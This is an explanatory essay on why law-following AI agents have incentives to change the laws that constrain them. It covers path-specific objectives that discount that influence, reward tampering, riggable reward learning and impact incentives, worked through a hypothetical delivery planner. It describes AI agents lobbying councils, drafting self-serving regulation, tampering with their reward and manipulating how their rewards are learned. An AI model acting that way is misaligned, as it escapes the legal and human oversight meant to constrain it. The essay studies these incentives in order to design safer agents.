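# Why an AI that ignores its own influence on the law may still change it as a side effect

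## Why would an AI that obeys the law want to change it?

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user wants them. Legal scholars have proposed such agents as a way to keep capable AI systems within the rules that already bind people and companies. But an agent that acts in the world can also influence how legislatures amend those rules, how courts interpret them, and how strictly officials enforce them. If a change in the law would make its task easier, the agent has a reason to bring that change about. One remedy is an influence-discounting design, in which the agent's choices are evaluated as if they had no effect on the law. This removes the agent's reason to steer the law but gives it no reason to avoid changing the law by accident.

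In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to plan deliveries in a city where an ordinance bans vans from stopping on the shopping streets before ten in the morning. The agent obeys the ordinance, and its influence-discounting design means it would gain nothing from a looser one, so it has no reason to lobby. It picks the lawful plan that scores slightly higher than the alternative. That plan lines up two hundred vans at dawn in residential side streets, where the ordinance does not apply. Residents complain, and within a year the council rewrites the ordinance. This is an incidental legal change, meaning a change in law, or in how people interpret or enforce it, that an AI causes without aiming to.

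The reason for wanting an influence-discounting design in the first place is easiest to see in an agent that lacks one.

### Obeying the law without valuing it

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent that are loyal to their users. An "AI henchman" treats legal penalties as just another drawback to weigh, and breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user on balance. A law-following agent serves its user only by lawful means. The proposal gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) over more obscure rules, and it lets the agent take some legal risk where the law is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

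O'Keefe and colleagues expect a capable agent to find the applicable law, reason about it, track changes in it and consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier writers on machine compliance mostly imagined programmers translating a short, fixed list of rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues don't assume this, because current language models can already read statutes in ordinary language and search for new ones. An agent that aims to obey the law in general has to track changes, because if it knew only last year's statutes, it would sooner or later break a new one.

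In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on designing AI systems around legal rules and methods. They count it as an advantage of law that when a legislature amends or repeals a statute, the standard for the AI's conduct updates "automatically", and nobody at an AI company has to decide what the new standard should be. They also note that developers will have to add constraints when the rules tighten and remove them when the rules loosen.

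That second direction matters here because an agent can obey a rule and still prefer a different one. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" from which people use rules as standards for their own and others' conduct. Someone who takes this view need not think the rules morally right. A driver can keep to every speed limit while campaigning to raise them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask for an agent that behaves like someone with Hart's attitude, whatever mental states it has or lacks. Such an agent keeps off the shopping streets until ten because the ordinance requires it. If it also valued what the ordinance protects, such as safe streets for morning shoppers, it would have a reason to keep the ordinance in place, but obedience alone doesn't give it that reason.

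A little notation makes the resulting incentive exact. Let $A(L)$ be the set of actions that law $L$ permits, and let $u(a)$ measure how well action $a$ performs the agent's task. The best result open to a perfectly obedient agent is

$$V(L) = \max_{a \in A(L)} u(a).$$

Suppose an amended law $L'$ permits everything that $L$ permitted and something more. Then $V(L') \geq V(L)$, since the agent can still do whatever it did before. The gain is strictly positive whenever the best newly permitted action is better than everything the old law allowed. O'Keefe and colleagues make the underlying point about users when they write that "every inherent law-following constraint is a tax on the principal's goals", where the principal is the person the agent serves. The principal therefore has a reason to want the constraint removed.

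Suppose the delivery planner scores 100 points a day if vans may stop at any hour and 90 under the ordinance, so repeal is worth 10 points a day. A lobbying campaign that lowers its score by 300 points and has a one-in-five chance of success brings an expected gain of 2 points a day, which outweighs the loss if repeal would last longer than 150 days. The planner can do all this without breaking any law. It would gain nothing from repealing a statute against arson, because that statute doesn't lower its score. A planner that serves one shop for one week would gain too little from repeal to justify any campaign. The incentive therefore applies to laws that hinder the agent's task, and it grows with the task's length and scale.

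O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this argument in their research agenda. They warn that law-following agents will have strong incentives to find legal ways of reaching their goals, including gaps that lawmakers would close if they knew of them. It is a short inference that agents would also have incentives to create gaps, since persuading a council to amend an ordinance is usually legal. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask what an agent may assume about its own influence when it works out the law by predicting how a court would rule. They say it should not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, hiding evidence, committing perjury or talking the President into a pardon, because none of these bears on whether the conduct is lawful. They compare this to American federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a question and may not base the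 prediction on a judge's being easy to bribe. Their examples don't settle whether an agent may count on influencing the court by respectable means, such as a well-argued brief.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can alter the function that computes this reward. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but certain squares switch the value of a rock or a diamond between minus one and plus one whenever the agent stands on them. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by setting both values to plus one and collecting everything. The law plays a closely similar role for a law-following agent, because it helps determine how well a plan scores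 and the agent can partly influence it. This parallel is an inference from work on reward functions, and it is imperfect. Changing a statute also affects the millions of others it binds, and societies that welcome citizens' attempts to change the law don't similarly welcome a machine altering its own reward.

### When AI helps to make the law

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers AI agents that go beyond lobbying and make or enforce law themselves. He expects AI agents to become subjects of law, users of contracts and courts, and eventually producers and enforcers of law. He points to early signs of the last role. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally, and some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. An agent that holds several of these roles at once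 can write rules that apply to itself. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces the existing ones loosely, to remove obstacles to its own online transactions.

Kolt argues that this raises a broader problem for building legal rules into AI agents. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote of "law taming code", meaning that governments could use law to make the internet easier to regulate. Building legal rules into AI agents is a similar idea, but it depends on the law coming from somewhere other than the agents it regulates. Once AI agents write part of the law and part of the code, Kolt says, the approach "becomes dizzyingly circular".

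His evidence that AI systems have access to lawmaking is stronger than his evidence that they have a motive to change the law. None of the drafting cases he lists shows a system tilting a law in its own favour. His nearest real example of self-written rules is the document that the AI company Anthropic calls a constitution for its Claude models. Earlier Claude models supplied first-draft text for many parts of it, but they did so at the company's invitation, and the document is a company specification with no legal force. Relying on the law to control AI would still be circular, however, if systems with no stake in the outcome drafted most of that law, because people would still be relying partly on AI.

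Kolt and colleagues treat AI participation in lawmaking as an open question for the field and name several risks. Law may lose legitimacy if it no longer comes from human participation and decisions, or if AI systems cannot meet the demands for transparency and public explanation that keep lawmakers accountable. AI systems could also end up in effect writing the laws that govern them, without any authority to do so, which would make law less useful as a means of control. Similar things have happened with human institutions. In regulatory capture, an industry comes to dominate its regulator, and in what the sociologist Lauren Edelman calls "legal endogeneity", organisations shape the content of the law that is supposed to govern them.

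One response they offer is to limit AI's role in lawmaking, so that people keep the consequential legal decisions and can step in where necessary. This would help a good deal against the self-serving drafter, but much less against the delivery planner, which drafts nothing and influences the council through letters, studies and the way it runs its vans. The limit could not cover every route of influence without stopping the agent from acting at all, because lawmakers also respond to ordinary lawful conduct.

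### Drawing the incentive

Causal influence diagrams can be used to check whether an AI's design gives it a reason to influence the law. Everitt and colleagues describe them as graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A square marks a decision by the agent, a circle marks another feature of the world, and a diamond marks what the agent tries to maximise. Solid arrows show causal influence. Dotted arrows run into decisions and show what the agent knows when it decides.

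The delivery planner's diagram needs four nodes. A square stands for its action, one circle for the law, another circle for the compliance cost (what it loses by keeping within the law), and a diamond for its score. The action has an arrow to the law, because lobbying or conduct can influence the council. The law has an arrow to the compliance cost, which has an arrow to the score. The action also has an arrow to the compliance cost, because some routes are harder to fit within the ordinance than others, and one directly to the score, for the parcels delivered.

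An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence something because doing so helps the AI reach its goal. In the account of Everitt and colleagues, that takes two things: the agent can bring the event about, and the event in turn raises its reward. Both require a chain of arrows. The agent can have an instrumental control incentive over the law only if some directed path runs from its action, through the law, to its score. Here one does:

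$$\text{action} \to \text{law} \to \text{compliance cost} \to \text{score}.$$

If the diagram is right about the world and contains no such path, the agent cannot have the incentive, however capable it becomes. A path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. The actual dependence may be nil, as it would be for a planner facing a rule that no council will ever reconsider. The diagram therefore shows that the law-following design leaves room for the incentive, but whether a particular agent has it depends on the costs and odds, as in the earlier arithmetic.

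Everitt and colleagues add that if every path from a node to the score passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. Applying this rule to courts, which is again an inference from work on reward functions, separates two things an agent might seek from a ruling. Suppose the planner asks a court whether "stopping" includes idling at a red light. A ruling that only clarifies what the ordinance already required helps the planner choose later routes, and most people would be glad for it to ask. A ruling that loosens the ordinance lowers the compliance cost itself. In practice a single judgment often does both, so the two are harder to separate in court than in the diagram.

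### Aiming at a change, foreseeing it, causing it unawares

An agent that causes a legal change may have intended it, or may only have known that it would happen. Criminal law already uses these terms, and O'Keefe and colleagues discuss them because many offences require a particular state of mind. They suggest that an intention consists largely in a disposition to take actions that further an end and to avoid actions that frustrate it. Knowledge requires only that the agent foresaw a consequence, whether or not that consequence counted in favour of acting. They hope that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will one day distinguish intention from knowledge, and meanwhile they would look to the agent's instructions, its training and its written reasoning.

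In the dawn parking example, the planner aimed at changing the law if it chose the plan so that angry residents would push the council into opening the shopping streets. One can test for this by supposing that the council could not act. A planner that aimed at the new ordinance would then look for another plan, because this one would no longer serve its purpose. If the planner predicted a new ordinance but chose the plan only for its savings in fuel and time, it foresaw the change without aiming at it, and it would choose the same plan even if the council could not act. If its model of the city did not include the council, it changed the law without knowing it.

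The diagram also separates these cases. An agent that aims to change the law chooses its action because of the whole path from action through law to score. An agent that only foresees the change has the arrow from action to law in its model, but it doesn't consider the law's effect on its score when it chooses. An agent that changes the law unknowingly lacks that arrow in its model, even though the arrow exists in the world. Such an agent may still be at fault. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest judging an agent's harmful act by what a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected. Applied to legal change, that standard would count against a planner that had read the council's minutes and still failed to anticipate a response to two hundred vans.

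A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that occur through chosen causal routes. Excluding the route from the law to the AI's score can remove the AI's reason to aim at legal change. Its actions can still change the law as a side effect, whether it foresees the change and is indifferent to it or doesn't foresee it.

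## How can an AI be made to ignore its own influence on the law?

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to build such an objective for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. One example is a person's political beliefs, which a system that recommends articles could shape to make that person's clicks more predictable. It is hard to say which beliefs the system should promote, so Farquhar and colleagues try to give it no reason to influence beliefs in any direction.

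Treating the law as delicate is an inference from Farquhar and colleagues' work, but the description fits. A company that programmed its delivery planner to promote the best traffic ordinance would first have to decide which ordinance is best, and that decision belongs to the council. Farquhar and colleagues also note that designers may leave something out of a reward to keep roles separate. They give the example of judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

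### Scoring a plan under counterfactual law

The designers first choose a default action for the planner, such as the route plan that a human dispatcher would have used. They then estimate the counterfactual law, which is the law as it would stand had the planner taken this default action instead of the one it chose. Finally, they score every candidate action as if the counterfactual law applied, whatever the action would really do to the council's decisions. With $L$ for the law, Farquhar and colleagues' formula for the score of an action $a$ is

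$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,L_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total score over the whole task, $a$ is the candidate action, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $L_{\bar a}$ is the law at each later moment as it would be after the default action. The policy $\pi$ is how the planner expects to make its later decisions, which affect the value of its current choice. The variable $\varepsilon$ represents chance events, such as the weather or the result of a council election, and the planner picks the action with the highest expected score over them.

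The formula combines two histories. The deliveries come from the history in which the planner takes action $a$, and the law comes from the history in which it takes the default action. Both histories have the same $\varepsilon$, so the same councillors win the election in each.

An ordinary score-maximiser uses the same formula with $L_a$, the law that its action would really bring about, in place of $L_{\bar a}$. Leaving out $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ for readability, one can split its total gain from choosing $a$ over the default into two parts:

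$$\mathcal{U}_{L_a,a}-\mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},\bar a}=\big(\mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},a}-\mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},\bar a}\big)+\big(\mathcal{U}_{L_a,a}-\mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},a}\big).$$

The first bracket is what the planner gains from the action under the counterfactual law, and the second is what it gains from the change in the law. The path-specific objective includes only the first bracket. The last term in that bracket, $\mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},\bar a}$, is the same for every candidate action, so the shorter formula can leave it out without changing which action is best.

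In the earlier example, the lobbying campaign lowered the planner's score by 300 points and had a one-in-five chance of winning a repeal worth 10 points a day. If the repeal would last a year, the first bracket is minus 300 points and the second averages 730, so an ordinary planner gains 430 points on average by lobbying. A planner with the path-specific objective counts only the loss of 300, so it doesn't lobby. If the council were likely to repeal the ordinance anyway, this planner would prepare for the repeal but still have no reason to lobby.

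### Cutting the arrows in the planner's model

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective leaves no instrumental control incentive over the protected variable. Their model divides the world at each moment $t$ into the protected variable, here the law $L_t$, and everything else, $S_t$, such as vans, parcels and the residents' moods. The planner's action $A_t$ affects both at the next moment. They also affect each other, and the score depends on both.

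The planner can influence the law by two routes. It can lobby the council ($A_t \to L_{t+1}$), or it can anger residents who then pressure the council ($A_t \to S_{t+1} \to L_{t+2}$). The proof deletes the arrows into the law from both the planner's actions and the rest of the world, starting at the present decision. If it deleted only the lobbying arrow, the planner could still have a reason to influence the council through the residents.

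The incentive requires a directed path from the action through the law to the score, and after the deletion no path from the action reaches the law. The incentive is also absent under its formal definition, which is that the planner's expected score would change if the law alone were set as though the planner had acted differently. In the cut diagram the law is the same whatever the planner does, so setting it this way doesn't change the expected score.

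With the arrows into the law removed, the law takes its counterfactual value $L_{\bar a}$. The ordinary total score in the cut diagram then equals the path-specific score in the full one, up to the constant already mentioned. If the agent that the designers train does as well as possible on the path-specific objective, it therefore also maximises the ordinary total score in the cut diagram, and it has only the incentives that the cut diagram allows.

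The proof keeps the arrows that run from the law to the score and to the rest of the world, so the planner still has to take account of the law, including its effect on rival companies' vans. The deleted arrows are missing only from the model that the planner optimises. In the actual city, the vans anger residents as much as before, and Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained this way may still systematically affect the protected variable as a side effect.

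The guarantee also covers only what the designers include in $L$. Suppose they include the text of the ordinance but not how strictly traffic wardens enforce it. A planner whose score improves when wardens are lenient then has an incentive to make them more lenient. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is limited partly because it is hard to know how to divide the real world into variables, and because deciding which variables to protect is a complicated ethical choice. To protect the law, the designers would need to include at least its enacted text, interpretation and enforcement.

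### Estimating the counterfactual law

Nobody observes the counterfactual law unless the planner happens to take the default action, so the designers have to estimate it. The method that Farquhar and colleagues consider most principled is to choose a default policy that the designers trust, written $\bar\pi$, and simulate how the protected variable would develop if that policy were in charge. The estimated law $n$ steps ahead is then a draw from

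$$p_{\bar\pi}(L_{t+n}\mid s_t,\ell_t),$$

the distribution of future law given the present law $\ell_t$ and the present state of everything else, $s_t$. This works if the designers can simulate the whole system well enough. For the delivery planner, they would need a model of how residents, shopkeepers and councillors would respond to the dispatcher's routes.

If the designers can't build such a simulation, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how the protected variable tends to change by itself. For example, the designers might know that the council reviews its parking rules every four years and usually tightens them a little. This takes much less modelling, but the designers have to know the usual pattern of change. For law, that pattern comes from a time when people and companies did the lobbying and parking, so it may be a poor guide once AI agents plan most deliveries. A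 cruder option is to treat the law as fixed at its present value, which suits a variable that changes little.

The dispatcher's plan is a better default than doing nothing because it resembles what would have happened without the AI. If the default were to do nothing, the delivery company would stop delivering, shops would run out of stock, and the shopkeepers might persuade the council to relax the ordinance. The planner would then score its routes under a looser law that the council isn't actually going to pass.

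A poor estimate of the counterfactual law leads to poor plans, but it doesn't bring back the incentive to lobby. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is true of all their estimation methods, because none of them leaves a path from the action to the protected variable. This holds only if the estimate doesn't depend on anything the present action causes. Suppose the designers forecast the counterfactual law from the number of complaints residents send in after the planner chooses its routes. The planner could then improve its score by influencing the complaints, which would restore the path from action to law.

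### Why experiments can't measure it

Trials in which some cities use the planner's routes and others use the dispatcher's can't always replace simulation. Farquhar and colleagues explain that trials can't in general reveal a path-specific effect that takes more than one time step. They rely on a theorem that Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl published in 2005. The problem arises when a variable responds to the action and then affects the score both through a path that the objective counts and through a path that it ignores.

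The residents are such a variable. If the dawn parking plan angers them, they may block the side streets and slow the vans, which counts towards the plan's score. They may also complain to the council, but any effect this has through the law doesn't count. To score the plan, the designers must combine the street blocking that would follow from the residents' reaction to the plan with the complaints that would follow from their reaction to the default, even though the same residents never live through both.

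Averages don't help. Suppose residents would block the side streets in half of all cities under the dawn plan, and in half under the default plan. Each city's council tightens its ordinance exactly when residents block the streets. The planner loses 20 points a day only if the side streets are blocked and the ordinance is tightened, because it then has nowhere to stop.

Under the counterfactual law, the dawn plan loses 20 points in half the cities, or 10 on average, if the same cities object to both plans. If no city objects to both, it loses nothing. In either case, a trial that assigned plans to cities at random would show blocked streets in half the cities under each plan. Setting the ordinance by lottery as well wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because no city would receive both plans.

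Farquhar and colleagues say that designers can still identify these effects with further assumptions, which are reasonable in a simulated environment, and that milder assumptions can sometimes put bounds on them. A simulator allows the comparison because designers can rerun the same city with the same chance events and change only the plan. The simulator must then accurately predict how the council would act. Designers can check its general accuracy against past votes, but they can't confirm what a particular council would have done about vans that never parked there.

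### Earlier designs with the same idea

Several earlier proposals also score an action as if it had no effect through some chosen channel, and Farquhar and colleagues present their framework as a generalisation of them. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea that she credits to Chris Olah. An agent takes an action $A$, which affects an outcome $C$ partly through a channel $B$, and the agent should maximise a utility $U(C)$ while ignoring its effect through $B$. Taylor's agent compares ways of acting, $d$ and $d'$, each of which is a probability distribution over actions:

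$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\,[U(C)],\quad B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\quad C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)),$$

where $A$ is a draw from $d$, $A'$ is a separate draw from $d'$, and $do$ marks a value set by intervention. Taylor calls $d$ optimal if no other distribution $d'$ scores higher while $B$ still responds to $d$.

The agent's own usual behaviour therefore serves as the baseline, so designers don't have to choose a default, but this can give odd results. A commenter on Taylor's post describes an agent that picks 0 or 1 and scores only if its opponent picks the other number. The opponent sees the agent's choice and always copies it. A legal equivalent is a planner that chooses between two streets when the council always closes the one the planner uses. Under Taylor's definition, the planner does best by choosing at random with equal odds. Its calculated score is then one half, although its real score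 is always zero.

Taylor also tried the definition on a ten-step game in which an agent makes paperclips and a person presses a shutdown button once there are eight. She looked for a decision rule that would stop the agent from making more paperclips after the button was pressed, but couldn't find one that was reflectively stable, which roughly means that an agent using the rule would want to keep it.

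In another exchange below the post, a coin that the agent can see determines whether someone presses a button. The agent should make a paperclip if the button will be pressed and a staple if it won't. Under a multi-step version of Taylor's definition, the agent ignores the coin and always makes whichever product is worth more, because it draws $B$ from a hypothetical world with a separate coin, and it can't learn anything about that coin from the one it sees. An agent that ignored evidence about future law in the same way could read that a new majority had won the council election and still plan as if it hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues' formula avoids this because the same chance events $\varepsilon$ occur in both histories. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* offers another variant, which makes the channel artificially independent of the action but requires assuming a probability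 distribution over actions.

Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to agents that can alter their own reward function. Their counterfactual agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy from the start. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent following the safe policy would walk to the user, who would set the reward to favour diamonds, and stay there. The counterfactual agent predicts this and collects diamonds, regardless of how it could change the reward function. It can learn to make these predictions if the reward function changes by the same mechanisms in the real world as in the hypothetical one.

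Under this design, the agent may still want information about the counterfactual. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a similar motive might forcefully interrogate its user, and by analogy a planner might press councillors to reveal how they would have voted. The analysis also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour. That assumption fails for law, because an ordinance binds every driver in the city. Farquhar and colleagues allow the protected variable to affect everything else, so their version fits law better.

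*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while they act. In its running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. A company is in a similar position when it can take a dispute to either of two courts and knows which is more lenient.

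A process for learning a reward function is unriggable if nothing the agent does changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. The agent can still manipulate such a process. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still one half, as is the chance of being rewarded for a black win, but the agent gains by switching because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

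For example, a lottery might assign an AI planner to the north or south of a city whose council plans to ban vans from whichever district the planner serves. If the planner persuades the council beforehand to ban vans from the other district instead, each district is still equally likely to get the ban, but the planner always avoids it. An AI can therefore benefit from influencing the law even when its influence averages out to zero.

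The stricter property is that the learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it. The child is in this position if both parents are certain to give the same answer. Armstrong and colleagues also give a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as making the reward function depend on what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

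### Predicting what a court would decide

The closest proposal in legal scholarship is to have an agent work out what the law requires by predicting what a court would decide, which ties its conduct to a human authority. *Law-Following AI* also considers letting the agent rely on its own legal judgment, but the agent might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Prediction has limits, since many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, nevertheless call predicting court decisions a crucial task for such agents, though they add that judicial opinions are imperfect data for this because they often leave out part of the reasoning behind a decision.

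An agent that estimates the law by predicting rulings may be able to influence those rulings. *Law-Following AI* excludes bribes from the prediction but leaves open whether the agent may count on its own lawful advocacy. The path-specific objective suggests an answer, though none of the legal sources found proposes it. The agent would predict how the court would rule if the agent had taken a default action. If the default is to leave the argument to competent lawyers on both sides, the prediction excludes the agent's unusually persuasive brief as well as its bribes. A default of filing nothing would have the agent predict the ruling in a case where one side never appeared, which is a poor guide to the law.

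The paper compares the agent's task to that of federal courts when they predict state law, which they do in disputes between citizens of different states if the state's own decisions are inconclusive. Lawyers call these predictions "Erie guesses", after the Supreme Court case *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. The comparison supports the rule against counting on bribes, but federal judges are less detached from state law than it suggests.

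Clerkin (2021) examines cases in which federal judges predict that a state's highest court would abandon its own precedent. Clerkin reasons that because a federal court has to apply the law as the state court would, it also has to change the law when the state court would. By the time the state court takes up the issue, the federal court may already have decided a case on the new view. AI agents could similarly affect the law if thousands of them acted on one prediction about an unsettled rule and a judge later treated their conduct as normal practice. An agent that predicted rulings under a default policy would leave that effect out of its forecast, provided the policy covered all the agents that shared the prediction.

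American lawyers also disagree about whether federal courts should try to predict state law. Glassman, in *Making State Law in Federal Court*, argues that the *Erie* decision doesn't specify how federal courts should determine state law, and that describing the task as prediction has confused them. He thinks they should use independent judgment. If an AI agent did the same, its power to sway a court wouldn't affect what it took the law to be. But it could still gain from a favourable ruling, so its designers would need to remove the incentive to seek one.

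## Why is ignoring an influence different from avoiding it?

An agent that gains nothing from a looser ordinance also gains nothing from leaving the ordinance alone. Farquhar and colleagues present their path-specific objective as a way to build an agent that doesn't intend to affect the protected variable. They distinguish this from building an agent that tries not to influence the variable, or one that tries to keep it constant. When the protected variable is the law, this difference leaves room for incidental legal change, for the following reasons:

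1. The agent scores every plan under the counterfactual law, so a plan's score doesn't depend on what the plan really does to the law.
2. Two plans that differ only in their effect on the law therefore get the same score.
3. If the plans also differ in some other way that affects the score, that difference alone decides between them, however small it is and however much their effects on the law differ.

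In the notation of the path-specific objective, the agent prefers plan $a$ to plan $b$ exactly when

$$\mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},\,a} > \mathcal{U}_{L_{\bar a},\,b}.$$

The laws that the two plans would really bring about, $L_a$ and $L_b$, don't appear in the comparison.

Applying these steps to law is an inference, but it fits Farquhar and colleagues' warning that such an agent "may still systematically affect" whatever the designers protect. The effect can be systematic because the agent's other goals may favour the same kind of plan every time. For example, if the cheapest way to deliver parcels usually annoys residents most, the agent will annoy residents in many cities.

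### Three plans for one city

The figures in this example are hypothetical. The delivery planner will lose 10 points later in the year because of the ordinance that bans morning stops on the shopping streets, unless the council loosens it first. The planner can choose from three plans. Plan A parks the vans in residential side streets at dawn, which draws complaints that have a 0.30 chance of leading the council to open the shopping streets earlier. Plan B uses the human dispatcher's usual routes and leaves the chance of an amendment at 0.02. Plan C diverts money from deliveries to lobbying and raises the chance to 0.95.

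For each plan, an ordinary planner subtracts 10 points times the chance that the old ordinance survives. Plan A, for example, scores $100 - 0.70 \times 10 = 93$. A planner with an influence-discounting design (a "discounting planner") takes plan B as its default. It therefore assumes a 0.02 chance of amendment whichever plan it chooses, and subtracts $0.98 \times 10 = 9.8$ points from every plan.

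| Plan | Points from deliveries | Chance of amendment | Ordinary score | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dawn parking | 100 | 0.30 | 93 | 90.2 |
| B: dispatcher's routes | 98 | 0.02 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| C: lobbying | 95 | 0.95 | 94.5 | 85.2 |

The ordinary planner lobbies. The discounting planner ranks lobbying last, as its designers intended, and the chance of an amendment falls from 0.95 to 0.30. But the dispatcher's routes would have kept that chance at 0.02, and the discounting planner rejects them because dawn parking scores 2 points higher. It would prefer dawn parking by the same 2 points even if dawn parking were certain to change the ordinance, or certain not to.

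An ordinary planner that was forbidden to lobby would also choose dawn parking, with a lead of 4.8 points over the dispatcher's routes. Discounting reduces that lead to 2 points because the planner no longer counts the benefit of the amendment, and the smaller lead makes the planner easier to redirect. If the company made the dispatcher's routes 3 points more productive, the discounting planner would switch to them, but the ordinary planner wouldn't.

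### When the new law would be stricter

Residents who object to vans outside their homes may well ask for a stricter ordinance. Suppose the planner can no longer lobby and the present ordinance does not lower its score. The council might extend the ban to the side streets, which would lower the score by 20 points. Dawn parking again leads to this extension with a probability of 0.30, and the dispatcher's routes lead to it with a probability of 0.02.

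An ordinary planner calculates an expected score of $100 - 0.30 \times 20 = 94$ for dawn parking and $98 - 0.02 \times 20 = 97.6$ for the dispatcher's routes. It chooses the dispatcher's routes because it counts the full expected loss from a stricter ordinance. The discounting planner subtracts 0.4 points from both plans, gets 99.6 and 97.6, and chooses dawn parking. Discounting here raises the chance of an incidental legal change from 0.02 to 0.30. It also makes the company worse off, since dawn parking really yields 94 points on average.

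More generally, let $k$ be the cost of the stricter law, $u_A$ and $u_B$ the points from deliveries, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the chances of the legal change. An ordinary planner avoids plan A when

$$k\,(p_A - p_B) > u_A - u_B.$$

With these figures, the condition holds whenever the stricter law would lower the planner's total by more than about 7 points. An ordinary planner therefore has a self-interested reason to be careful about provoking laws that would lose it many points. A discounting planner lacks this reason because it compares only $u_A$ and $u_B$.

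The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers effects that lower the agent's expected score as well as effects that raise it. The incentive therefore includes reasons to keep a law as well as reasons to change it, and a design that removes the incentive entirely removes both.

Discounting therefore makes an agent less likely to cause legal changes that would help it, and can make it more likely to cause changes that would hurt it. The overall effect depends on which kind of change its plans tend to produce. If people usually respond to an AI's unpopular conduct by restricting it, an ordinary agent would have reason to avoid many of the legal changes that a discounting agent causes as a side effect.

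### Impact incentives

The discounting planner changes the law without gaining anything from the change, so it has no instrumental control incentive. It does have an impact incentive, which is a wider notion: an agent's tendency to influence something, whether the influence helps it reach its goal or is only a side effect of its best course of action. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines the term in a chapter co-written with Eric Langlois, Chris van Merwijk, Shane Legg and Tom Everitt.

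To apply the definition, one chooses a baseline policy $\pi'$, a way $\delta$ of measuring the distance between two states of the law, and a threshold $c$. The agent has an impact incentive over the law if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\delta\big(L^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\,L^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$$

for some possible chance events $\varepsilon$. Here $L^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the law that results when the agent follows $\pi$ and those events occur. The condition covers every optimal policy because an agent with an equally good policy that leaves the law at the baseline doesn't need to move it. Such an agent might still pick the other policy by chance, so the absence of an impact incentive doesn't guarantee that the law stays put.

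In the example, let the baseline be the dispatcher's routes. Let the distance be 1 if the ordinance differs from what it would have been under those routes, and 0 otherwise. Dawn parking is the discounting planner's only optimal plan. It raises the chance of an amendment by 28 percentage points, so the ordinance ends up different in at least 28 per cent of cases. The planner therefore has an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

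In the stricter-law case, each planner has only one of the two kinds of incentive. The ordinary planner has no impact incentive, because its best plan is the baseline. But it does have an instrumental control incentive, because its score would fall from 97.6 to 92 if the law were as likely to tighten as under dawn parking. The discounting planner has an impact incentive but no instrumental control incentive.

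Carey also proves that the causal influence diagram is enough to tell whether an impact incentive over the law is possible. It is possible exactly when both the law and the score are downstream of the agent's decision. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, an impact incentive doesn't require a path from the decision through the law to the score. The decision can affect the law along one path and the score along a separate one.

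If the law isn't downstream of the decision, every policy leaves it where the baseline does, so the distance is zero. If the score isn't downstream of the decision, the baseline is as good as any other policy, and its distance from itself is zero. Carey proves the other direction, where both are downstream, with a case in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the law and the score both copy its choice. The agent does best by choosing 1, so if the baseline policy always chooses 0, the agent's best choice always moves the law.

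The discounting planner's impact incentive shows up in a diagram that includes both the actual law and the counterfactual law. The cut diagram in Farquhar and colleagues' proof doesn't show it, because it describes only what the planner optimises. In the fuller diagram, the action has one arrow to the actual law and another to the score. Of the two laws, only the counterfactual one has an arrow to the score. Carey draws a recommender system in the same way. The posts it shows still affect users' actual opinions, but its reward depends on the clicks users would make if they held the counterfactual opinions.

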